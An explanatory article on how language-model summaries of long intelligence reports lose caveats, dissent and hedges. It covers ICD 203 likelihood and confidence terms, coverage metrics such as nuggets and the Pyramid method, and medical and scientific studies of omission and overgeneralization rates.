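# Errors of omission in language-model summaries of long intelligence reporting

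## Intelligence reporting and the summaries made from it

An error of omission in a summary is the loss of information that the source contained and the reader needed. Intelligence services are exposed to such errors because they collect far more text than decision-makers can read, so someone has to condense it. Analysts and staff officers once did all of this work themselves, but by 2024 some had begun giving part of it to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence if it leaves out a warning about the source or a report that supports a different conclusion. A smaller loss occurs when "may" in the original becomes "likely" in the summary, which makes the claim seem more certain than the analyst judged it to be.

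### From raw report to short brief

In *AI and expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate the collection and interpretation of information to an intelligence service. Collection produces raw reports, such as a case officer's account of what a source said, a linguist's translation of an intercepted call, or an imagery specialist's description of a satellite photograph. Each report covers one piece of information and usually does not address the larger question.

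An analyst then reads many raw reports and writes a finished assessment that answers a question and gives reasons. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council, describes this step as adding a layer of judgement, the "so what?", to analysis. Finally, someone shortens the assessment for a reader who has only a few minutes, into a form such as a page in a minister's folder, a slide, or a paragraph read aloud to a commander.

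*Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It provides for "tearlines", shortened versions of a report at the lowest classification level that still protects sources and methods. It also requires enough sourcing information for readers to find and retrieve the originals, so someone reading a short version can go back to the long one. A machine summary pasted into an email may not include that information.

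In a hypothetical case, an analyst receives forty reports over ten days, and the analyst's commander wants to know only whether a certain missile brigade has left its garrison. The reports, some from human sources, some from intercepts and several describing satellite images, do not all agree.

### What a report contains besides its claim

One of the forty reports might contain the claim that the brigade left on the night of 11 March. A reader who has to act on that claim needs much more information, and either the raw report or the assessment built on it should provide that information.

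| Element | Example from the brigade file |
|---|---|
| Source description | A clerk in the brigade's supply unit, whose earlier reports proved accurate |
| Access | The clerk did not see the departure but heard about it from a driver |
| Caveat | No second source confirms the departure |
| Collection gap | Cloud hid the garrison from satellites on 13 and 14 March |
| Likelihood term | The brigade has "likely" left |
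| Confidence level | The analysts have "low confidence" in that judgment |
| Dissent | One agency thinks that the launchers went for routine maintenance |

In its wider sense, "caveat" means any statement that limits a report's claim, including a dissent or a note about indirect access or a collection gap.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and amended since, requires US analysts to include most of this. Analysts should describe what affects the quality of their sources, including access, motivation, possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception. They should distinguish underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and acknowledge significant contrary information. The customer should hear when two agencies' judgments differ significantly. Under the directive, the customer should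 also receive the message the analyst meant to send, a standard that could serve as a test for any summary.

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, is stricter about wording. Analysts must take their description of an intelligence source from the source document, and must indicate and explain any substantial change. Shortening "a source with indirect access" to "a source" is arguably such a change, and a model can make it without indicating or explaining it.

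### Likelihood and confidence

A likelihood term expresses how probable an event is. ICD 203 ties seven such terms to ranges of probability and gives each a synonym, which makes two sets of terms. Analysts must use one of the sets, and the directive strongly discourages mixing them in one product.

| Term | Synonym | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
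| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The "likely" band covers 25 percentage points and the "almost certain" band only four, so swapping a term for its neighbour changes the meaning more in some parts of the table than in others. The table does not include "may", "could" or "suggests", which are hedges: they mark a claim as less than certain without giving it a probability. Someone who replaces "may" with "likely" therefore adds a probability that the original author never gave.

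A confidence level, normally high, moderate or low, rates how well founded a judgment is rather than how likely the event is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with two weak and conflicting reports might also put the chance that a brigade has left at 50%, but with low confidence. One good satellite image could move the analyst's estimate to 5% or 95%, while another toss of the coin would leave the estimate for heads at 50%.

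ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse the two. As a result, a summarizer that is short of space can keep "The brigade has likely left its garrison" intact and drop "We have low confidence in this judgment."

The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, according to a National Intelligence University paper that covers information to April 2019 and was released under a freedom-of-information request (ODNI, 2024). Most agencies used the same three labels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Senior readers complained, and the confusion continued after the 2015 revision separated the two kinds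 of statement. The current text mentions what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still does not define high, moderate or low.

The paper also questions whether the two measures are fully independent. In its example, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense with moderate confidence, but calling an invasion "almost certain" with low confidence does not. It also notes that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products.

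Changes in stated likelihood are therefore easier to check in a summary than changes in stated confidence. Changing "likely" to "very likely" crosses a published boundary at 80%. A reader can also see when "moderate" confidence has become "high", but there is no common scale for measuring the size of that change.

### How a language model makes a summary

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words; in English, four tokens make roughly three words. To write a summary, the model takes in the source and an instruction, then produces the summary one token at a time. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

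If the forty reports on the brigade average 1,500 words, the file comes to 60,000 words, or about 80,000 tokens. Leading models in 2026 have context windows several times that size, so the whole file fits, though the model may not use all of it. A service whose approved system has a window too small for the file would have to split it into batches, summarize each and combine the summaries.

An extractive summary copies selected sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary consists of new sentences. Language models normally write abstractive summaries unless the user asks for quotations. Extraction can lose a hedge only by dropping or shortening the sentence that contains it. Rewriting can also keep the claim but alter its hedge, and the new sentence reads as smoothly as the original.

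Either way, a summary has to leave out most of its source, and is meant to. A 200-word brief on the brigade is one three-hundredth the length of the original reporting. An omission is therefore an error only if the reader needed the missing information to answer their question.

### Three losses in one passage

Take three sentences from the brigade file, the first from report 1, the second from report 20 and the third from report 40:

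> A single source with indirect access reported that the brigade left its garrison on the night of 11 March. Satellite imagery from the afternoon of 12 March showed six of the brigade's eighteen launchers still in their shelters. The brigade may be moving to its wartime firing positions.

A model might condense them to this:

> A source reported that the brigade left its garrison on the night of 11 March. The brigade is likely moving to its wartime firing positions.

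The first sentence of the summary is true, but it omits the caveat about a single source with indirect access. The second changes "may" to "likely", which a reader trained on ICD 203 will take to mean 55 to 80%. The summary also omits the imagery from the middle of the file showing that a third of the launchers had not moved, although this bears more directly on the commander's question than anything else in the passage. A checker who compares each sentence of the summary with the file could catch the change to "likely" but would miss the imagery, because no sentence in the summary mentions it.

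Each of these is a summary omission, which is information in the source that the summary's purpose requires but the summary leaves out or weakens. If the commander had asked only which reports mention wartime firing positions, leaving out the launchers in their shelters would have been correct.

Researchers who study how people monitor automated systems use similar terms for different events. Suppose a program watches satellite images of the garrison and should raise an alert when launchers drive out. If they drive out and no alert comes, that is an aid miss, the failure of an alarm or monitoring device to signal an event that occurred. If the duty officer has the same images on another screen, does not look at them because there was no alert, and reports that all is quiet, the officer has made an operator omission error, a failure to respond to an event because the automated aid did not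 point it out.

The operator omission error is made by the officer, not the program. A more careful officer would have looked at the images anyway and caught the departure that the aid missed. Psychologists have measured such errors in experiments and attribute them to automation bias, the use of an automated cue in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. A summary omission, by contrast, is a defect in the text, whether or not anyone reads it.

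### What intelligence services have disclosed

techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, said in a January overview that language models were unlikely to be trusted with finished intelligence reports for the foreseeable future. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, to examine how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers. The study concluded that AI can increase the uncertainty inherent in intelligence and that its users needed additional guidance.

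The clearest public description of summarizing comes from the US Marines. Major Victor Castro, a communications officer with the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, told reporters in early 2025 that the unit had used generative AI on its 2024 Pacific deployment to summarize situation reports and similar material. DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* also quoted Castro as saying that such tools were available for both unclassified and classified systems. A colleague, Captain Kristin Enzenauer, gave commanders AI summaries of foreign media coverage of the unit. Another officer used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports, according to *MIT Technology Review* reporting carried in OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*.

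On 9 April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in a speech that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported the speech. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing the report as AI's work without human involvement. Neither outlet reported what the document was about or how the agency checked it, so it is hard to tell whether it was a routine digest or something more ambitious.

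Ellis said the agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms over the next few years. These would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, he said, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the head of an assessment, and many busy readers read nothing else. If a model drafts them, its output determines which caveats they include, at least in the first version. Comparing drafts with the standards might catch some omissions, provided that the tool also checks the underlying reports.

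Other agencies have concentrated on labels and human review. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works from imagery and maps, puts a standard notice on AI-generated products to tell readers that what they see "has not been touched by human hands", as its director explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* in June 2025. A commander can learn from the notice who or what made the product, but not what the product leaves out. At the National Security Agency (NSA), Deputy Director Tim Kosiba promised in August 2026 that a human would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output. But in the remarks that ExecutiveGov reported, Kosiba tied the checking to compliance with the law, and a lawful summary can still omit the six launchers.

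US intelligence agencies are under strong pressure to adopt AI quickly. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, September 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). A June 2026 article in the CIA's journal, which gives its author's view and not the agency's, warned that analysts who are short of time may accept generated text uncritically. It recommended that agencies require analysts to mark which parts a model contributed and describe the prompts used.

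Neither the Marines' account of their summaries nor the reported version of Ellis's speech includes figures on how often the tools leave out something important. Most measurements of such omissions come from medicine, science and business meetings, where researchers can publish both the source and the summary.

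## How omissions are defined and counted

Most checks on machine-written summaries involve taking each sentence of the summary and looking for support in the source. This measures faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what the summary contains. Such a check would miss an omission like the six launchers in the brigade file. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that the established automatic metrics have the same weakness, since they mainly test text that a model has produced.

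To find omissions, a checker has to list the important facts in the source and look for each one in the summary. The summary's coverage is the share of those facts that it includes.

> Faithfulness = summary sentences that the source supports ÷ all summary sentences
>
> Coverage = key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts in the source

*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025), a paper on documentation for AI tests, gives an example of an entry that is faithful to its source but misleading because of what it omits. Suppose a source states that a test is mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions on Portuguese. If a model lists only "Portuguese" as the test's language, the entry is perfectly faithful because it contains nothing false, but it will seriously mislead anyone who relies on it.

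A summary can include every key fact and still contain invented statements, so deciding whether to trust it requires measuring both coverage and invention. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) scored machine-written answers to web searches only by the key facts in them, and left invented statements to a separate evaluation. Under that scoring, an answer with every key fact and three invented statements would get full marks.

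### What makes a missing fact an omission

A fact counts as an omission if it is salient, meaning that it deserves a place in the summary, and the summary does not cover it. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, use this definition for an automatic detector of omissions in hospital summaries. In set notation:

> Omissions = { facts in the source that are salient } ∩ { facts in the source that the summary does not cover }

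People can disagree about both judgments, even the second, which looks mechanical. When two clinicians independently marked whether 300 sentences from patients' notes were reflected in a summary, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the difficulty comes from partial coverage, as when a summary mentions a lung infection but not when the symptoms began.

Plain coverage gives every key fact the same value. A checker who thinks that some facts matter more can give each fact a weight *w*, and a mark *c* of 1 if the summary conveys the fact and 0 if it does not:

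> Weighted coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Marks between 0 and 1 are useful when a summary keeps only part of a fact, such as "a source" where the report had "a single source with indirect access".

### Scoring with lists of key facts

Researchers who test search engines and summarizers call the items on the list of key facts "nuggets". The method goes back to a 2003 paper by Voorhees for TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly series of shared tests that the US standards agency NIST organizes. An assessor first lists facts that an answer either contains or doesn't, and marks each one "vital" if any good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is good to have but not necessary. The assessor then reads each answer and ticks off the facts that appear in it, even if the wording differs.

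Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, adapted the method to longer reports by turning each nugget into a question with a set of acceptable answers. For the brigade file, one nugget might be "How many launchers were still in their shelters on the afternoon of 12 March?", with "six" and "a third of them" both acceptable. Their scheme, ARGUE, measures recall over the nuggets (coverage) and precision over the report's sentences (close to faithfulness). It also requires citations so that a checker can trace each sentence to a document.

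Mayfield and colleagues consider the framework better suited to reports that inform an analyst than to reports that produce new analysis. A digest of forty reports on a missile brigade is the first kind. But they also assume that the source documents are truthful, and an analyst cannot assume that about a clerk's hearsay. A list of nuggets for intelligence would therefore have to include facts about the sources as well as the information they provide.

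One established way to weight facts is the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004. Several people summarize the same material, and each fact gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. In an example about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation against two Libyans appears in all four summaries and gets a weight of 4, while the date of the indictment appears in three and gets a weight of 3. This is sensible for news, but for intelligence it might undervalue the facts that are easiest to lose, because a dissenting view that three of four analysts forget to include gets a weight of 1.

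Coverage scores also depend on the length of the list of claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), one model split news articles into about 22 claims on average and another into about 14. A summary tends to score higher against a few broad claims than against many narrow ones, so coverage figures are comparable only when they come from the same list, or at least from lists made by the same person or model.

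### The brigade summary, scored

Suppose an analyst draws up 20 key facts from the brigade file. Fourteen support the main judgment that the brigade has left its garrison. The other six qualify it:

- the clerk heard about the departure from a driver and did not see it
- no second source confirms it
- cloud hid the garrison on 13 and 14 March
- six of the eighteen launchers were still in their shelters on 12 March
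- the analysts have low confidence in the judgment
- one agency thinks that the launchers went for routine maintenance

A model writes a summary that includes 13 of the supporting facts and two of the qualifying ones, the cloud and the lack of a second source. The file supports every sentence in the summary.

| Key facts | On the list | In the summary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14 | 13 | 93% |
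| Qualifying | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| All | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The summary includes nearly the whole case for the departure but only a third of the reasons to doubt it, so a commander who read it would be more certain of the departure than the analysts were. The scores don't reflect this imbalance, because faithfulness is 100% when no sentence is false, and overall coverage of 75% looks respectable for a short brief.

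The overall figure cannot show this, because a different summary with 10 supporting facts and five qualifying ones would also score 15 out of 20, yet be much safer to act on. Weighting the facts can distinguish the two summaries. If each qualifying fact counts three times as much as a supporting one, the original summary scores (13 + 6) ÷ (14 + 18), or 59%, and the alternative scores (10 + 15) ÷ 32, or 78%. However, the choice of three is arbitrary, and someone who favours a particular summarizer could choose a weight that improves its score. Reporting coverage separately for supporting and qualifying facts avoids the need to choose a weight.

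The figures also depend on how finely the analyst divides the facts. If the analyst had split each of the four missing qualifying facts into two, the same summary would have conveyed 15 facts out of 24, and its coverage would have fallen to 63%.

### Omissions beside invented statements

Invented statements, or hallucinations, have attracted more attention than omissions. Doctors who have checked medical summaries against patients' records have found that omissions are at least as common.

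In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from 10 physicians in San Diego on 147 summaries of patients' notes. The comments included 46 reports of missing information and five of invented or erroneous information. One physician complained that a summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in one of the summarized notes. The physicians generally liked the tool, and favourable comments outnumbered any single type of complaint.

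The nine-to-one ratio counts comments that physicians chose to write, not errors found in a systematic search. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, for input and output together. Another 27 comments concerned limits of this kind, and Kahl and colleagues acknowledge that the small window may also have caused some of the omissions. One of the five "hallucinations" was a summary that described a heart-valve disease as moderate where the cardiologist had written "severe". That summary also lost information from the source, so the hallucination and omission categories overlap.

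A more systematic comparison found a much narrower gap. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency doctors checked each summary section by section. They found at least one omission in 47% of the summaries, at least one hallucination in 42%, and at least one contradiction of the notes in 10%. Only a third had no errors. The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur.

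The 42% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the researchers categorized, GPT-4 had filled in one of the resulting blanks. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. The worst error, however, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a blank with a probable stroke when the patient's diagnosis was migraine.

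Asgari and colleagues, whose work Kahl and colleagues cite, reported an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47% in an evaluation of 450 clinical notes. These rates are much lower than the 47% and 42% from San Francisco, mainly because the units differ. A summary with thirty sentences has thirty chances to contain an error, and a single error puts the whole summary in the 47%. Comments, summaries and error rates cannot be averaged together, but omissions outnumber inventions in all three studies, by margins ranging from slight to nine to one. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, which examined tools that write up consultations, also found omissions more often than hallucinations and factual errors.

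A model's omission rate means little without the rate for the person who would otherwise have written the summary. Doctors, for example, also leave things out of their summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, and one of the AI's strengths was that it had not omitted important information.

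It is uncertain how far these findings apply to intelligence reporting. The emergency notes had a median length of about 800 words, each described one visit, and doctors broadly agree on what a discharge summary is for. The brigade file is about 75 times as long and contains reports that contradict each other, which should make omissions more likely. But both hospital tests used 2023 versions of GPT-4, so the absolute rates may be well out of date.

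### Every summary omits something

One could object that all this counts a summary's purpose as a defect, since any brief has to drop nearly everything in its source.

Summaries have to leave facts out, so a measure that penalizes every missing fact will penalize good summaries too. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a text-comparison model trained to reward near-complete retention of facts. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency was 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the model before that training. The trained model may have given good summaries low scores because they omitted facts.

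Coverage avoids this problem only because someone first decides which facts a particular reader needs for a particular purpose. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions in San Diego arose because the tool used one fixed instruction for everyone, although emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things in a record. A summary that was adequate for one group could therefore have omitted facts the other needed.

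Mayfield and colleagues treat nuggets as "opinion, not fact". They recommend that whoever writes the request for a report should also decide what belongs in it, since two assessors would draw up different lists. A coverage score is therefore less objective than it looks, but it is not arbitrary. For example, a commander who has asked whether a brigade has left its garrison can say whether the summary needs to mention that six launchers are in their shelters.

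ICD 203 already calls for American intelligence analysis to include source descriptions, uncertainty and contrary evidence, so part of the list of what a summary should keep exists before anyone asks a question. Lack of space is a weaker justification for leaving all of these out of a summary than for leaving out a detail such as the name of a garrison town.

A length limit can make full coverage impossible. If 20 key facts do not fit into 200 words, the fair comparison is with what a skilled person could include in the same space.

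### Tests on intelligence-type text

There appears to be no published count of omissions in summaries of classified or raw intelligence reports. Measurements are scarce even for open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one had measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system, and it reported 4%. The reviewers found no shared benchmark and little work on verification or reporting. The form they used for the 48 most relevant papers had a field for hallucination but none for omission, so the review would not have singled out a paper that counted omissions.

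One open research question listed by the US Air Force is how to verify that a model's intelligence summaries comply with ICD 203. The intelligence staff of the 55th Wing raise it in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, where their concerns are fabricated sources, untraceable results, and identical inputs that produce different outputs. They do not mention the omission of caveats or contrary evidence, although the directive covers both.

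*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to counting omissions. Its system collects news articles about an event, generates strategic questions and has a language model answer each one from the five most relevant passages. An intelligence analyst with ten years' experience edited 94 of these summaries, most of which would have concerned the war in Ukraine, until they met professional standards. The analyst's insertions amounted to 49.6% and the deletions to 2.3%. The analyst also sorted the errors by type and found that more than half of the summaries were incomplete and 18.6% contained inaccurate information.

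This fits the medical pattern and comes from an intelligence analyst, but it is one person's opinion of an older system. The insertions also overstate the omissions, because some were the analyst's own conclusions and were not in the source, such as the suggestion that Moscow might be short of long-range missiles. The count of incomplete summaries is better evidence because it includes only summaries that left out important information from the passages.

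A small cut in a summary can remove the answer to a reader's question. In a German experiment described in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) gave 29 soldiers 50 news reports about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. About half the soldiers had AI search, automatic summaries and automatic tagging of names and places. They scored an average of 18.2 points for their factual answers, against 11.5 for those without AI. The experiment did not count omissions, but the paper includes a sample summary. The soldiers had to answer who controlled the area, and this summary dropped the original sentence's description of the town as rebel-held.

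*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which systems searched four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian and wrote English reports of up to 2,000 characters. Each request described the person asking as well as the question, and some questions appeared twice with different people asking. NIST's assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions per request. The best systems covered about 23% of the nuggets. The system with the highest share of supported sentences, 64%, covered only 18% of the nuggets.

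The missing three-quarters may include nuggets that the models never read, because a system first had to find the right articles. A nugget also counted only if the cited article fully supported the sentence, and some nuggets may not have fitted into 2,000 characters. The marking is uncertain too. For one of the top systems, human assessors put coverage at 23% and an automatic judge at 50%. Still, Lawrie and colleagues conclude that accurate citation is close to solved for systems with reasonable checks, but coverage is not.

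Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, tested situation reports, the kind of document the Marines summarized on their Pacific deployment, though these were about natural disasters. Kumar derived a list of 15 types of information from professional humanitarian reports and used it to score 121 human reports and 261 that models had written from social media posts. The models were judged against the human reports' scores rather than a perfect score. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, the best combination of model and instructions scored 0.827 and the human reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

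Across three disasters, the machine-generated reports contained only 5 to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day, though they looked complete because they touched on the expected topics. Few of the missing figures are summary omissions in the strict sense, since most of them did not appear in the source posts either.

Professional reports often mark figures as unconfirmed, but the model that sorted the material scattered these hedges across several small groups, and none of the 15 types in the final list covers them. A summarizing model could therefore have presented every unconfirmed death toll as fact without losing points for completeness.

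## Caveats that drop out of summaries

The most detailed measurements of lost caveats come from summaries of scientific papers, where a caveat is often a limit on who or what a result applies to. "Patients in this trial improved" is a narrower claim than "patients improve", and a summarizer can turn the first into the second by dropping three words and changing the tense. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports how often language models make such changes.

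The study covered 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts, half of them medical, came from eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 full articles all reported clinical studies. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to those in wide use in March 2025, such as ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

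### What counted as an overgeneralization

Two coders marked each text as "generalized" if its conclusions took at least one of three forms, and as "restricted" otherwise.

| Form | In the abstract | In the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic claim | Disinformation harmed participants' beliefs about climate change | It undermines individuals' beliefs |
| Present tense | Coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase them |
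| Recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet | The diet should be considered |

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to Peters and Chin-Yee.

Some abstracts already contained generalized conclusions, so the main measure is a difference:

> Overgeneralization rate = share of summaries with a generalized conclusion − share of originals with one

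Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The model broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed three.

### Rates by model and by request

Each model received a plain request for a summary. Some also received a request to work step by step, and another not to "introduce any inaccuracies". The table gives the rates for medical abstracts, in percentage points.

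| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |

The rates for the worst three models, LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, range from 26 to 73 points. One LLaMA 3.3 summary called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract claimed only that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks.

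Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models. The results got worse in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but did not test the idea. Another possibility, also untested, is that an instruction to avoid inaccuracies does not lead a model to keep the limits on a claim, because a sweeping sentence need not contain anything false.

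Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of its versions produced summaries that differed significantly from the abstracts. That is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalized summaries, only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, a model they count among those that did differ significantly. A sample of 100 abstracts is too small to distinguish the two models.

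The full articles could be compared with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new studies for clinicians. The experts' conclusions were not detectably broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalization, for example, the figure for the models would be 76%. The comparison left out Claude, so the gap may be narrower for the models that did best on abstracts.

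### The abstract as the standard

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the coders treated the wording of the abstract as the limit of what a summary could properly claim. Grawitch argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper and that scientists routinely generalize much further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to do some interpreting. On this view, many of the "errors" come from judging summaries by the rules for abstracts.

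The objection is right that the coders counted generalizations without judging whether they were justified, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge. "Coffee does not increase premature heartbeats" may be a fair conclusion from a good trial. The 73% is therefore not the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor.

It does not explain the comparison with *Journal Watch*. Those experts were also interpreting studies for busy readers, but they kept closer to the articles than the models did. Abstracts are also not always the most cautious part of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That test used one model and one publisher's journals, but it suggests that some caveats are already missing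 from the abstract before a model summarizes it. In *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters told Live Science that a generalization can seem helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

The objection is weaker still for intelligence, because the analyst who wrote the assessment has already done the interpreting. Under ICD 203, the customer should receive the message the analyst meant to send, so a summarizer should not extend it. The rates may not carry over, however, because a change of tense that broadens a medical claim can be harmless in a military one, as when "the brigade left" becomes "the brigade has left" and the meaning stays nearly the same.

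### Models of 2026

Most of the newer models in the 2025 study overgeneralized more than the older ones, but even the newest are now well out of date. Grawitch tried the three requests on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's paper as the text, and the models did not reliably make the same generalizations. Grawitch calls this test anecdotal, and it used only one paper. There does not seem to be a full repeat of the study on 2026 models.

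The closest existing test is of research agents, models that search for sources and write a report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) define "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* as drawing a stronger or broader conclusion than the cited documents warrant. They extract a report's main conclusions, then have one agent search the cited documents for support and another search for evidence that qualifies or contradicts each conclusion. A judge model scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They consider conclusions that score 3 or more materially misleading.

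These are the results on the largest of their four sets of questions:

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The judge model's scores are rough. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed that the problem was material in only 62% of the cases the judge had scored 3 or more. Even so, the gap between 27% and 93% is too wide to be explained by noise in the scoring.

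The ranking has also changed. Claude models kept closest to the source in 2025, but here they smoothed about twice as often as OpenAI's. The two tests measure different things, so this does not prove that Claude got worse, but it is a good reason not to choose a summarizer based on last year's ranking.

People still write more informative summaries than recent models, at least in tests. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had annotators rank human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. Annotators ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of the pairings, depending on the model. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence.

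Liu and colleagues found that the models used fewer modifiers per noun phrase than the human writers did. This may mean that the models also dropped caveats, since intelligence reporting often expresses them through modifiers such as "single" or "unconfirmed". Liu and colleagues did not count caveats themselves.

### Dissent and conflicting accounts

A dissenting view limits a claim by offering an alternative, and a summarizer can omit the dissent without changing the wording of the claim.

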